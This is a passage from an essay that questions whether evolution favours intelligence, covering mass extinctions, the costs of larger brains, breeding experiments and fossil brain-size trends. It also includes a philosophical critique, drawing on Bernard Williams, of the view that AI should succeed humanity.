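Klotz's evidence about the asteroid is weaker than it first appears. He points out that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped species to survive. But a trait can be missing from such a list because nobody has measured it well, and brains do not fossilise. According to the review *Whence the birds*, some researchers have linked the distinctive brain anatomy of modern birds, among other features, to the birds' survival when the other dinosaurs died out. Birds differed from other dinosaurs in many other ways, so this link does not show that their brains helped them survive, but it makes the record less one-sided than Klotz suggests.

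A bigger problem is that none of these catastrophes tested general intelligence. No species alive 66 million years ago could have foreseen an asteroid, let alone stored food or tried to deflect it. Klotz calls this a fair point that he cannot dismiss, but answers, correctly, that no species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. The mass extinctions therefore provide no evidence about general intelligence in either direction.

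They count against Drake's view of mass extinctions. If small bodies, broad diets and burrows mostly explain which animals survived, then catastrophes do not push intelligence upwards in the way his view requires. The complaint about measures is useful here because it prompts a check on a claim that flatters humans.

### Do only intelligent species endanger themselves?

Klotz's suggestion that only general intelligence endangers the species that has it is probably too strong. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes laboratory experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas veronii*. The bacterium prefers less alkaline conditions, but it made its surroundings so alkaline that the whole population died. Biologists call this ecological suicide. When the researchers added a buffer, a substance that slows changes in acidity, the population survived.

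Living things have also altered the entire planet without intelligence. May mentions the first appearance of oxygen in the atmosphere as an upheaval caused by life itself. Cyanobacteria, which come first in Klotz's table, produced that oxygen.

Neither example quite matches the human case. The bacteria died in a laboratory vessel while the rest of their species survived elsewhere, and cyanobacteria survived the oxygen they made. A narrower version of Klotz's claim still looks right: no other known species has gained the power to kill all its members within a few thousand years.

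Work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives the narrower version some support. They used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could be. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they rule out any higher risk. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably even lower. Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias it, but they found that this observation selection effect would distort the result only slightly under most assumptions.

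No such calculation is possible for nuclear or biological warfare, because earlier humans never faced them. Since the natural risk is low, human-made dangers could easily be larger.

Nobody knows whether intelligence creates more danger than it removes. Technology, large numbers and a worldwide range may have made humans safer from natural disasters, a possibility that the calculation excludes by design. Klotz thinks that intelligent species create dangers faster than they learn to control them, and calls the result "rapid and predictable". But his only example is humans, who have not died out, and one case cannot establish what usually happens.

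If he is right anyway, only the necessity claim suffers. Evolution could still produce intelligence often, but it would not last long each time.

### Sutton and the point of view of the universe

The charge of anthropocentrism comes mainly from people who welcome AI as humanity's successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes their ideas as gradually gaining momentum, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) responds by calling for a new humanism.

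Sutton is the best-known scientist among them. In the interview with Patel, he warned against a sense of "entitlement", the feeling that because humans were here first, things should always go their way. He asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as saying, when asked about AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, that he does not think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". His invitation to take the point of view of the universe similarly suggests that anyone who objects is merely taking the human side.

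The philosopher Bernard Williams denied that the universe has a point of view. His posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* begins with the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who celebrated humanity thought this importance was very great. People today who call humans an insignificant speck think they have rejected the old belief, but they still place humans on the same scale, at the bottom. Williams thinks there is no such scale, and so no test of cosmic importance for human activities to fail. He finds it unsurprising that humans are important to humans.

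He then considers whether favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually gave reasons beyond race itself, such as false claims about the intelligence of other races. But people who hear that someone is trapped in a burning building treat the fact that the person is human as reason enough to attempt a rescue.

Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer would replace species membership with another property, such as rationality or self-awareness. Williams asks why that property should matter. If it matters because people value it, then humanity matters too, because people also value humanity. If it is "simply better" that the world should contain it, the argument again assumes a cosmic scale of value. Anyone who would hand the future to AI because it is more intelligent also has to explain why intelligence should matter.

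Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, fair and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who have given up all loyalty to their own species may have no answer to this, because any reluctance they feel to agree could be one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at that point.

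The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that people can believe suffering is bad, whoever suffers, without appealing to a cosmic order. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies on Williams's behalf that a person may care more about suffering or rationality than about humanity, but that person's values have no firmer foundation than anyone else's. If Savulescu means that suffering is bad independently of what anyone cares about, he relies on a view of ethics that Williams rejected and that philosophers still dispute.

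Grau's reply also limits what Williams can prove against Sutton. The notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* point out that humans who side with non-humans are still judging from a human point of view. Sutton could therefore stop appealing to the universe and say that he, a human being, admires designed minds and is glad to see them take over. Williams has no argument that this is a mistake. He only argues against the suggestion that Sutton's preference is more objective than that of people who disagree.

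Williams does not think humans may ignore other beings either, since he regards sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook. Grau stresses that being human can matter morally without settling how much it matters. The humane outlook could also extend to machines if they turned out to have interests.

*Why I am not a successionist* is an example of loyalty to humans in this debate. Its author would rather see actual human descendants spread across the planets than a supposedly better AI successor, even if the descendants spread more slowly and had less well-being in total. The essay compares succession to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. However admirable the llamas are, they are not the chimpanzees' descendants, so their takeover is unlike the evolution of humans from earlier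 apes.

The comparison challenges Sutton's description of AIs as our offspring. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see them that way. Patel answered that kinship would not be enough in any case, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to them. His reply also poses a problem for critics of succession, because it means that a successor's character matters as well as its ancestry.

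Another argument for succession does not appeal to the point of view of the universe. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that if AIs displaced humans, civilisation would continue under their control, so the future might still contain a great deal of moral value. This is a better argument, but it depends on whether the lives of AIs would be worth anything, either to the AIs or to anyone else, and their greater intelligence would not show that they would be.

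### Why a forecast does not settle what is good

Sutton's forecast is easy to confuse with his advice. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying both that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* states the reasoning more crudely, as the view that AI may destroy human civilisation because "it's just the next step in evolution".

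It is a mistake to conclude that an outcome is good because it is forecast. That conclusion needs a further premise about what is worth wanting, however much we know about what will happen. Everyone alive today will die, but few people conclude that death is good or that hospitals should close. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat horror at the idea of machines in control as evidence that it will not happen.

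Trying to prevent something inevitable is pointless, but this doesn't help Sutton much because his forecast is loose enough to cover augmented humans and both good and bad results. Even if some kind of succession were certain, people could still influence which kind, how soon and on what terms. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary, which is a sensible human standard.

Klotz is more careful to separate facts from values. He grants that people cannot infer what they ought to do from the history of evolution, and uses that history only to question the factual belief that general intelligence is a proven success.

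### What the charge can and cannot show

The charge of anthropocentrism is a criticism of someone's reasons for holding a belief, and people can believe true things for bad reasons. Even if humans study the history of brains out of vanity, fossils can help to show whether brains have grown in most lineages. The charge does rule out a weak argument for a trend: humans are clever and arrived late, so evolution must have been directed towards cleverness all along. Anyone who still expects a trend needs evidence that does not start from humans.

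Even if humans have no special place in nature, it does not follow that intelligence will level off. The human level of intelligence would have no special place either, so it would be an odd coincidence if the limit of all possible intelligence fell exactly there. There may still be a limit, perhaps even one close to the human level for animals with brains like ours, but it would have to come from something like the energy that a larger brain uses or the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a larger head. Those facts about bodies and environments would be the same whatever humans thought of themselves.

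## When natural selection favours more intelligence

A larger brain needs more energy and takes longer to grow, so natural selection enlarges it only while animals with slightly bigger brains leave more surviving young than their neighbours. Whether more intelligence helps also depends on the environment, since the same improvement in memory can raise an animal's number of offspring in one environment and lower it in another. The combined argument for superintelligence starts from the premise that natural selection rewards intelligence, which is too strong without that qualification.

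### How selection settles on an amount of brain

Suppose some animals in a population inherit slightly better memories than the rest. The better memory will spread if it gains them more offspring than they lose by growing the extra brain tissue, and will tend to disappear if it gains them fewer, however useful it is in other ways. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Dornhaus concludes that evolution "does not promote open-ended increases in intelligence", or in any other trait.

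A toy example with invented numbers shows where the increase stops. Let b be the amount of brain an animal has beyond the minimum it needs to stay alive. Suppose the benefit of the extra brain is 10 ln(1 + b), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each added unit helps less than the one before. Suppose too that every unit costs the same amount, c, and that costs and benefits both count surviving offspring. Then:

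net gain = 10 ln(1 + b) − c × b

Slightly enlarging a brain of size b adds benefits at a rate of 10/(1 + b) and drawbacks at a rate of c. The net gain is greatest where the two rates are equal, at b = 10/c − 1. The best brain size is therefore 4 when c = 2 and 9 when c = 1.

| Extra brain (b) | Benefit | Net gain when c = 2 | Net gain when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 16.1 | **8.1** | 12.1 |
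| 6 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 23.0 | 5.0 | **14.0** |
| 12 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 13.6 |

With c = 2, selection moves a population at 2 up to 4 and a population at 6 down to 4. The population then stays at 4 until conditions change. Food that is easier to get might lower c, and a more demanding environment might raise the benefit. Doubling the benefit has the same effect on the optimum as halving c. If c is 10 or more, the optimum is no extra brain.

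The real benefits of a larger brain need not grow logarithmically. If they grew in proportion to brain size, and faster than the costs, no size would be best and selection would enlarge brains without limit. Anyone who thinks natural selection makes intelligence rise forever needs a reason to expect benefits to grow in something like this way, or conditions to keep changing to favour larger brains.

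Changeable environments are often proposed as a reason intelligence evolves, since an animal that can learn doesn't have to wait for its descendants to evolve the right behaviour. But Dornhaus points out that learning is an advantage only within a certain range of rates of change. If the best behaviour stays the same for many generations, an animal does better to be born with it. Past experience doesn't help when conditions change very fast or the available cues are unreliable, so choosing at random works as well. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at finding their way by landmarks, while those in open water, which has no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

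### The price of a brain

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, according to figures that Klotz takes from the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and Aiello and Wheeler proposed that human ancestors evolved a smaller one once a richer diet made a large gut unnecessary, which freed energy for a larger brain. Their proposal, the expensive-tissue hypothesis, explains how these ancestors had enough energy for a larger brain, but not what advantage it gave them.

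Bigger brains also take longer to grow. Chimpanzees reach adult brain size between the ages of two and five. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, cite older studies that put the human figure at five to seven years and newer brain scans in which total volume peaks at about 12. Across primates, species with larger brains start to breed later. A mother who uses more energy on her own brain and her offspring's brains also has less left for producing more young.

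Some of the drawbacks of intelligence, such as the time spent learning, have little to do with brain tissue. Dornhaus compares cactus bees, which are born knowing what their one kind of flower looks like, with bumble bees, which can learn to get food from almost any flower. A young bumble bee may spend a long time learning what a flower is. The cactus bee doesn't need to learn this and makes few mistakes, but it can live only where its cactus grows.

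### Breeding experiments with guppies and flies

If brains use resources that the body needs for other things, animals bred for larger brains or better learning should get worse at something else. Researchers have tested this directly.

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) set up three breeding stocks descended from wild guppies in Trinidad. Within each stock, they bred one line for larger brains relative to body length and another for smaller brains. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which describes a later experiment on the same fish.

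Large-brained female guppies did better than small-brained ones in a learning task that involved telling numbers apart. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts. The quick response to selective breeding shows that wild guppies already carried the inherited variation needed for larger brains. Their brains must therefore have stayed smaller for some other reason, plausibly because larger-brained guppies have fewer offspring.

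Whether the benefits of a larger brain outweigh that drawback seems to depend on predators. When the researchers housed the animals with predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males had no such advantage. Natural selection might therefore favour larger brains in a dangerous river even if they would be a net disadvantage in a safe pond.

The benefit to learning is less certain than the change in brain size. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the inference that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned to reach a female through a maze faster than small-brained males did. But when researchers later tested 96 seventh-generation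 females, repeatedly switching which choice earned food, brain size did not predict how the fish learned. Larger brains probably help guppies with some problems and not with others. Aiello was wary of extending the results to other species, and told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she would like to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

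Experiments on fruit flies avoid the dispute about brain size because the researchers selected for learning itself. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, used populations that had evolved to learn better. In each generation, flies could taste two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later laid eggs on the same two jellies without the quinine, and the researchers bred only from eggs on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants. Larvae from these populations competed less well for food than larvae from control populations. The larvae had not been trained, so the disadvantage came with the ability to learn, whether or not they used it.

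Selection on other traits can make learning worse. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, tested flies from populations selected for long life and found their learning ability almost 40 per cent lower when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Flies bred for better learning had shorter lives. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies became worse learners as their populations evolved to survive better on poor food. This result is the most direct evidence against a general push towards intelligence, because learning declined without anyone selecting against it.

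Better learning doesn't always have such large drawbacks. In *What are the costs of learning?*, parasitic wasps selected for fast learning lived as long as control wasps and laid as many eggs. Yet once selection stopped, their learning gradually fell back towards its original level, which suggests a small disadvantage that the other measurements missed. *The quick are the dead* also provides some evidence of a disadvantage in the wild, where pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release than quicker ones.

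### Fewer deaths but more extinctions

Biologists have done breeding experiments on only a few small, fast-breeding animals. To include large, slow-breeding ones, they compare species, but the results of these comparisons appear to conflict.

Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, tested the cognitive buffer hypothesis, that large brains protect animals by letting them change their behaviour when something goes wrong. Across 224 bird species from polar, temperate and tropical regions, they found that adults died less often in species with larger brains for their body mass. Cockatoos, for example, weigh about the same as willow ptarmigans but have brains three to four times the size, according to Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007). Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*,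 later found that, among 384 species, larger-brained ones also have longer maximum lifespans.

Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared brain size with extinction risk in about a tenth of living mammal species, using the international Red List of threatened species to grade the risk. Mammals with relatively larger brains were more vulnerable, mostly because they reproduced more slowly, although in primates larger brains were also directly linked to risk. One of the researchers told Inside Science that they had expected the opposite.

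Both findings can be true, because one is about how often individuals die and the other is about how quickly a population can replace them. Imagine a small-brained species that loses 30 of every 100 adults each year and can raise up to 60 young to adulthood when conditions are good. A large-brained species loses only 10 adults but can raise at most 15 young. Both can replace the adults they lose. If hunters then kill another 10 of every 100 adults in each species, the small-brained species loses 40 a year and can still replace them all. The large-brained species loses 20 and can replace only 15, so it shrinks, even though its adults still die half as often.

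Better survival of the young may partly offset this disadvantage. *Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 comparison of primates, found that larger-brained species started breeding later but lost fewer of their young before adulthood, enough that a mother could have as many surviving offspring over her lifetime. Their populations still can't grow as fast, so they recover more slowly after a disaster.

The effect of brain size on extinction may also have changed over time. The ecologist Eric Abelson found that over the past 40 million years, carnivores with larger brains were less likely to go extinct, except among the very largest species. His earlier work found the reverse for mammals alive today. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, he suggests that humans have changed which species die out. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger-brained mammals were more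 likely to survive the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, even though human hunters were among the likely causes. Perhaps slow breeding was less of a handicap against ancient hunters than it is against modern farming and guns, but none of these studies tests that.

Dembitzer and colleagues also found no difference between extinct and surviving species in how fast brain size had evolved. The survivors probably already had larger brains before the crisis, so more intelligent species could have survived it without any species becoming more intelligent.

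### Why human brains became so large

Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size after the australopiths, the small-brained, upright-walking relatives that came before *Homo*. Either the benefits of a larger brain must have outweighed its drawbacks, or brains must have grown as a side effect of something else. Researchers have proposed several causes.

In ecological explanations, intelligence evolved because it helped animals find food and survive. Animals that have to extract food from shells or soil tend to rely more on learning, and hunting large animals may have further increased the value of planning. The African savannah often features in these explanations, but Dornhaus objects that many other large mammals live there and none evolved anything like human intelligence. An ecological explanation therefore has to include something different about how human ancestors fed themselves.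 Cooking is one possible difference, since it makes more of the energy in food available.

According to social explanations, the hard problems that favoured intelligence came from dealing with others. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argued that life in large groups required bigger brains, and he found that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its complex processing. But Dornhaus notes that group size predicts cognition poorly in carnivores, birds and insects.

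In social competition, unlike in problems with food, the value of one animal's brain depends on the brains of its rivals, and this can produce an arms race. In the toy example with c = 2, if the 10 in the benefit increases by 1 for every unit of extra brain that the average rival has, the population settles at 8 instead of 4. If the 10 increases by 2 for every unit, the best brain is always 4 units larger than the average rival's and the race never ends. Real costs would presumably stop it at some point, because the cost of each extra unit would rise as brains grew. An arms race could therefore explain a very large increase in intelligence, but an endless one only if the benefits of outwitting rivals kept pace with the costs for ever.

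Culture could also make intelligence more valuable. If a group knows how to make tools or make poisonous plants safe to eat, a young animal that learns well from others gains more than it could by solving the same problems alone. Better learners might then add to the group's knowledge, which would make learning even more useful. Cultural explanations fit the unusual human talent for imitation, but they don't explain why this process started in one lineage and not in other apes that learn from each other.

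Sexual selection can favour intelligence even if it doesn't help survival. If people preferred clever or entertaining partners, cleverness would spread for the same reason as the peacock's tail. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller developed this idea, and Dornhaus thinks it explains more than its rivals do. It accounts for the speed of the change and the lack of any clear early benefit. It also accounts for the rarity of human-like intelligence, since what a species finds attractive is largely arbitrary. On this view, there is no more reason to expect aliens to be as intelligent as humans than to expect them to have peacocks' tails.

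But the same arbitrariness makes the idea hard to test. Dornhaus herself says that a scientific explanation must predict how intelligent unstudied species will be. If almost any trait could have become attractive, the idea doesn't predict which species will end up with large brains.

Petersen (2023), in *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence*, gives sexual selection a more practical form that does make predictions. In his model, people want intelligent partners because fire, shelter and language keep children alive, and these matter more as the climate gets colder. In milder periods, the most successful couples pair a strong partner with a clever one, which leaves average brain size about the same. In a severe ice age, couples do best if both partners are clever, so brains grow. Petersen therefore expects little change before the first severe ice age, about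 676,000 years ago, and rapid growth during the next few. He argues that the skulls fit this pattern, but concedes that few are complete enough to measure. He also knew the broad pattern before he built the model, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

Correlations between species are unlikely to show why natural selection favoured intelligence. If primates in larger groups have larger brains, group life may have enlarged their brains, or brains that grew for other reasons may have made larger groups possible. Human intelligence also evolved only once, and researchers can repeat that event only in computer simulations.

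### González-Forero's energy-budget model

The biologist Mauricio González-Forero has built a computer model that tries to grow a human brain from the energy costs up. It works as follows:

1. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her genes influence the division at every age.
2. Her brain spends part of its energy on learning and remembering skills.
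3. She uses those skills to get more energy. Some challenges she faces alone and some with a partner, while others set her against another individual or set her and a partner against another pair.
4. The more energy she gets, the more she can grow, and the more mature egg follicles she has, the more offspring she leaves.
5. Mutations that change how she divides her energy spread if they raise her lifetime number of offspring.

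The researchers can then change one condition, run the evolution again and see whether the brain still grows. Unlike a correlation, this tests whether the condition causes the growth, at least in the simulated animals.

In the results González-Forero and Gómez-Robles review, brains and bodies of human size evolved when individuals faced 60 per cent of their challenges alone against the environment, 30 per cent with a partner and 10 per cent in competition between groups. Individuals also had to keep gaining substantially from learning as they became more skilled; otherwise, brains stayed smaller. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that culture could meet this condition, because in a group with plenty of accumulated knowledge there is always more worth learning.

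In the model, hard ecological problems and something like culture drive brain growth. Competition does not, and cooperation makes brains smaller because individuals can rely on a partner's skills instead of developing their own. This is evidence against social explanations only to the extent that the model represents social life accurately. Its individuals meet partners of their own age and have no friendships, reputations or long memories of who cheated whom.

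The model leaves out sexual selection. Its simulated females reproduce by cloning, so there are no males and no choice of mates. It also gives every individual the same chance of surviving each year, whatever her brain size, which leaves out the survival benefit that Sol and colleagues found in birds. The model therefore can't show that either sexual selection or better survival was unimportant in real humans.

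The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, as well as a long childhood followed by a growth spurt and adolescence. However, the researchers searched for the mix of challenges that best matched each species' adult size, and adjusted several other values by hand until growth looked roughly right, which makes these matches less impressive. How each simulated species grows to its adult size is a better test, and the results are mixed. Growth in *Homo sapiens* looks fairly realistic, but simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early. The brain of the simulated *Homo habilis*, an early species, swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles consider unlikely to have happened.

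The model's most surprising implication is that the human brain may be a by-product. In the model, selection acts on the number of egg follicles and doesn't directly favour large brains. Brains grow because, under the right conditions, mutations that increase the number of follicles also tend to increase brain size. If the ancestors start with small bodies, the link reverses and brains shrink. The simulated brain is still useful, because it stores the skills that bring in energy.

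This conclusion follows partly from the assumptions. With survival fixed and fertility tied only to follicles, brain size could not have been under direct selection, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. But the model shows that brains of human size can evolve without direct selection for cleverness, which many biologists had thought implausible. It also corrects the toy example's assumption that a population always reaches the best amount of brain. The way bodies develop limits which combinations of traits can evolve, so evolution may stop short of the optimum or go past it. By the time simulated brains reach modern human size, individuals with slightly smaller brains would leave more offspring, but smaller brains don't evolve.

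Human brains could still grow again. Miles holds that natural selection cannot raise human intelligence any further, but an optimum under present conditions doesn't show that no change in benefits or drawbacks could raise that optimum. People who expect a continued rise, however, need to identify the change that would cause it, because more time under the same conditions would not be enough.

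## Whether brains have grown over time in the fossil record

If larger brains are an advantage only under some conditions, it matters how often animals have encountered those conditions. Drake thought the fossil record had settled this question by showing that brains had grown steadily in all varieties of animals. The astronomer Carl Sagan agreed and defended the idea in a written exchange with Mayr, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996).

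Sagan accepted that evolution does not plan ahead, but he thought that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr replied that almost every lineage has managed without it. For about 2 billion years, life consisted only of bacteria and similar simple cells. None of their lineages became intelligent, and neither did the fungi or plants that came later. Mayr credited only one of the more than 28 main divisions of the animal kingdom with intelligence, the group that includes all animals with backbones, and he was doubtful about octopuses and their relatives. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have existed and noted that only one has founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. He concluded that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence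 or such intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

Sagan answered that bacteria are our ancestors, so they did evolve intelligence. But Lineweaver points out that Mayr meant the bacteria that did not become our ancestors, whose lineages have had about 3 billion years to become intelligent and have not done so. Sagan had a better reply to Mayr's figure of 50 billion. He argued that either we can't generalise from Earth, in which case Mayr's figure is not evidence about other planets, or we can, in which case we should also conclude that a planet full of species produces at least one with technology.

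Sagan and Mayr may both have been right about Earth. Sagan was thinking of the most intelligent animals alive at any one time, and Mayr of ordinary ones. The cleverest animals could have become much cleverer over hundreds of millions of years while nearly everything else stayed as it was.

### Jerison's plot and the elephant's nose

Drake and Sagan relied mainly on Jerison, who spent decades measuring the brain cavities of living and fossil animals. His best-known graph shows the EQ of several groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years. The lines start close together near the bottom and fan out upwards, with the human line ending at the top. According to Lineweaver, who redrew the graph, the last common ancestor of humans, dolphins, carnivores and hoofed mammals lived about 85 million years ago and had an EQ of about 0.2. Carnivores and hoofed mammals now average about 1, and he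 puts both humans and dolphins at about 8. His figure for dolphins is high compared with *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024), which gives 4 to 5 for the dolphins that come closest to humans, and 6 to 7 for humans.

Lineweaver does not think the graph shows a trend towards intelligence, though he considers it probably the best evidence there is for one. His main objection is that Jerison chose to plot the trait in which humans are extreme. For comparison, Lineweaver drew a rough graph of a "nasalization quotient", nose length divided by body length. It also rises over 200 million years, with elephants at the top because they have the longest noses among their living relatives. The ancestors of an animal with an extreme trait almost certainly had less of it, so the line leading to that animal will slope upwards whatever happened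 to other animals. The same method could appear to show a trend towards a poor sense of smell, because the parts of the brain that process smells are unusually small in humans.

Lineweaver also objects that the human line represents one species, while others represent thousands. He expects that if every species had its own line, some would go up, some would go down and the vast majority would stay level.

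Three lines in Jerison's graph rise after separating from the human one: birds, dolphins, and the carnivores and hoofed mammals. Lineweaver draws a second version without them, in which all the growth is on the line leading to humans. He argues that they are poor guides to life on other planets because they inherited much of their genetic machinery from ancestors they share with us. But that has much less bearing on whether brains have grown in many lineages on Earth, and these three lines would count as evidence that they have.

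The comparison with elephants therefore shows that the human lineage is not evidence for a general trend, but it doesn't settle whether brains have tended to grow in other animals. Answering that requires studying many lineages that researchers did not choose for their large brains.

### How the largest brain can grow without a general push

Even a rise in average brain size would not show that evolution favours larger brains. Gould explained why in *Full House* (1996) by comparing evolution to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement with a wall on one side. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so over time he tends to end up further from it, even though he doesn't prefer that direction. Gould was writing about complexity, but the argument also applies to brains, because a brain must be some minimum size to run a body.

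In a passive trend, the average or the maximum rises only because lineages spread randomly away from a lower limit. Suppose 1,000 lineages start with the smallest possible brain. At every step, each lineage's brain size goes up or down by one unit with equal probability, except that a lineage at the limit can only go up. After n steps, the average distance from the limit is close to √(2n/π). About one lineage in 1,000 is more than 3.29√n above the limit, so the largest brain will be roughly that far from it.

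| Distance from the wall | After 100 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 16 |
| Largest of 1,000 lineages | about 33 | about 66 |
| Commonest value | 2 | 2 |

After 100 steps, 73 per cent of the lineages are still within 10 units of the wall. The leading lineage of the 1,000 has climbed from 0 to 33 by luck, though anyone who followed only that lineage might think some force had pushed it up. The maximum rises further with more time, so chance alone would produce a new record in each geological period.

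In a driven trend, most lineages are more likely to increase than to decrease. If each step in the example goes up 60 per cent of the time, the average after 100 steps is about 22, the most common value is close to 20, and very few lineages remain near the wall.

A passive trend can still involve natural selection. In each lineage, selection may favour a larger or smaller brain because of, for example, a new predator or a poorer diet. The trend is passive if, across all the lineages, selection favours smaller brains about as often as larger ones.

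The palaeontologist Daniel McShea proposed several ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. One is to check whether the minimum brain size rises over time. It should rise if there is a general push upwards, because the smallest-brained lineages would be carried along too, whereas in a passive trend some lineages stay near the wall. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants, well away from the wall, and see whether increases outnumber decreases. A third is to examine a group whose founder already had a fairly large brain. In a passive trend only the wall makes the overall distribution lopsided, so a group that started far from it should spread about equally in both directions. If that group is also skewed towards larger brains, there is probably a general push upwards.

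Each test can mislead. The minimum brain size might rise because a disaster happened to kill the small-brained species, and comparing ancestors with descendants requires knowing the ancestors, most of which left no skull.

### What the mammals show

Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, argue that Jerison's data show brains becoming more varied more clearly than they show change in one direction, which makes a directional trend hard to distinguish from a random walk. To test for a trend, they collected brain and body sizes for 511 mammal species, 212 of them known only from fossils, and checked whether, within each group, species from more recent genera had larger brains for their body size. They dated extinct genera from fossils and living genera from genetic estimates.

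Brains grew over time in the sample as a whole, but Shultz and Dunbar could not distinguish the change from zero in the branch of the carnivores that includes cats, or in cattle, deer and other ruminants. The rise was steepest in monkeys and apes, nearly four times as steep as in the carnivore branch that includes dogs and bears.

Some groups without a clear rise may still have had one. The estimated rise for rhinoceroses and tapirs was steeper than that for dogs and bears, but it came from only 12 species, too few to rule out chance. The insect-eating mammals, which showed no rise, included only four fossils. Shultz and Dunbar also found steeper rises in groups with more species that live in stable social groups, which fits Dunbar's earlier social explanation of intelligence. But the comparison covered only about ten groups, and it used the social habits of living species to explain changes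 that took place millions of years ago.

Relative brain size can also rise with little change in the brain, because EQ goes up when bodies shrink. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), Jeroen Smaers and colleagues examined more than 1,400 species, 107 of them extinct, and found that major shifts in the relation between brain and body size often mainly involved marked changes in body size. The mammals with the largest relative brain sizes had reached them in very different ways.

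Most of the changes came after one of two upheavals, the mass extinction 66 million years ago or a period of cooling 23 to 33 million years ago. Smaers told Clemson University that dolphins, elephants and great apes all reached their extreme proportions after the cooling. This clustering looks more like a response to new conditions than a steady increase. However, "after the cooling" covers more than 20 million years, and the timing doesn't show that the cold caused the changes.

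Some of the changes were decreases. A researcher on an earlier study had expected a few increases but was surprised by how many there were, and that there were any decreases, according to Live Science's *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains*.

One large decrease in relative brain size happened just when Drake would expect an acceleration. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, used CT scans to measure the brain cavities of 34 mammals from the period after the dinosaurs died out. Good skulls from the first 10 million years of that period had been very rare, but recent finds in New Mexico and Colorado filled part of the gap. Brains grew in those years, but bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below its level in the time of the dinosaurs. Mammals evidently did not need large brains relative to their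 bodies to take over the empty habitats.

Relative brain size then rose independently in several groups between 56 and 34 million years ago, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and the ancestors of horses and whales. Most of the growth was in the neocortex and in a region that helps to control eye movements. Many of the older, smaller-brained groups died out. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that once habitats had filled up, competition began to favour better senses and quicker reactions. They found that meat-eaters and omnivores ended up with relatively larger brains than plant-eaters, which fits their idea, but the skulls show only the order of events and cannot confirm that competition was the cause.

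These skulls are the best evidence for Drake and Sagan's view, since brains grew in several lineages at once while smaller-brained rivals disappeared. They also complicate the simplest version of Gould's explanation. Relative brain size could fall after the extinction only because mammals were not already at the wall, so the wall alone may not explain the later rise. But that rise happened in a particular period, after 10 million years in which relative brain size had fallen.

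### A curved relation between brain and body

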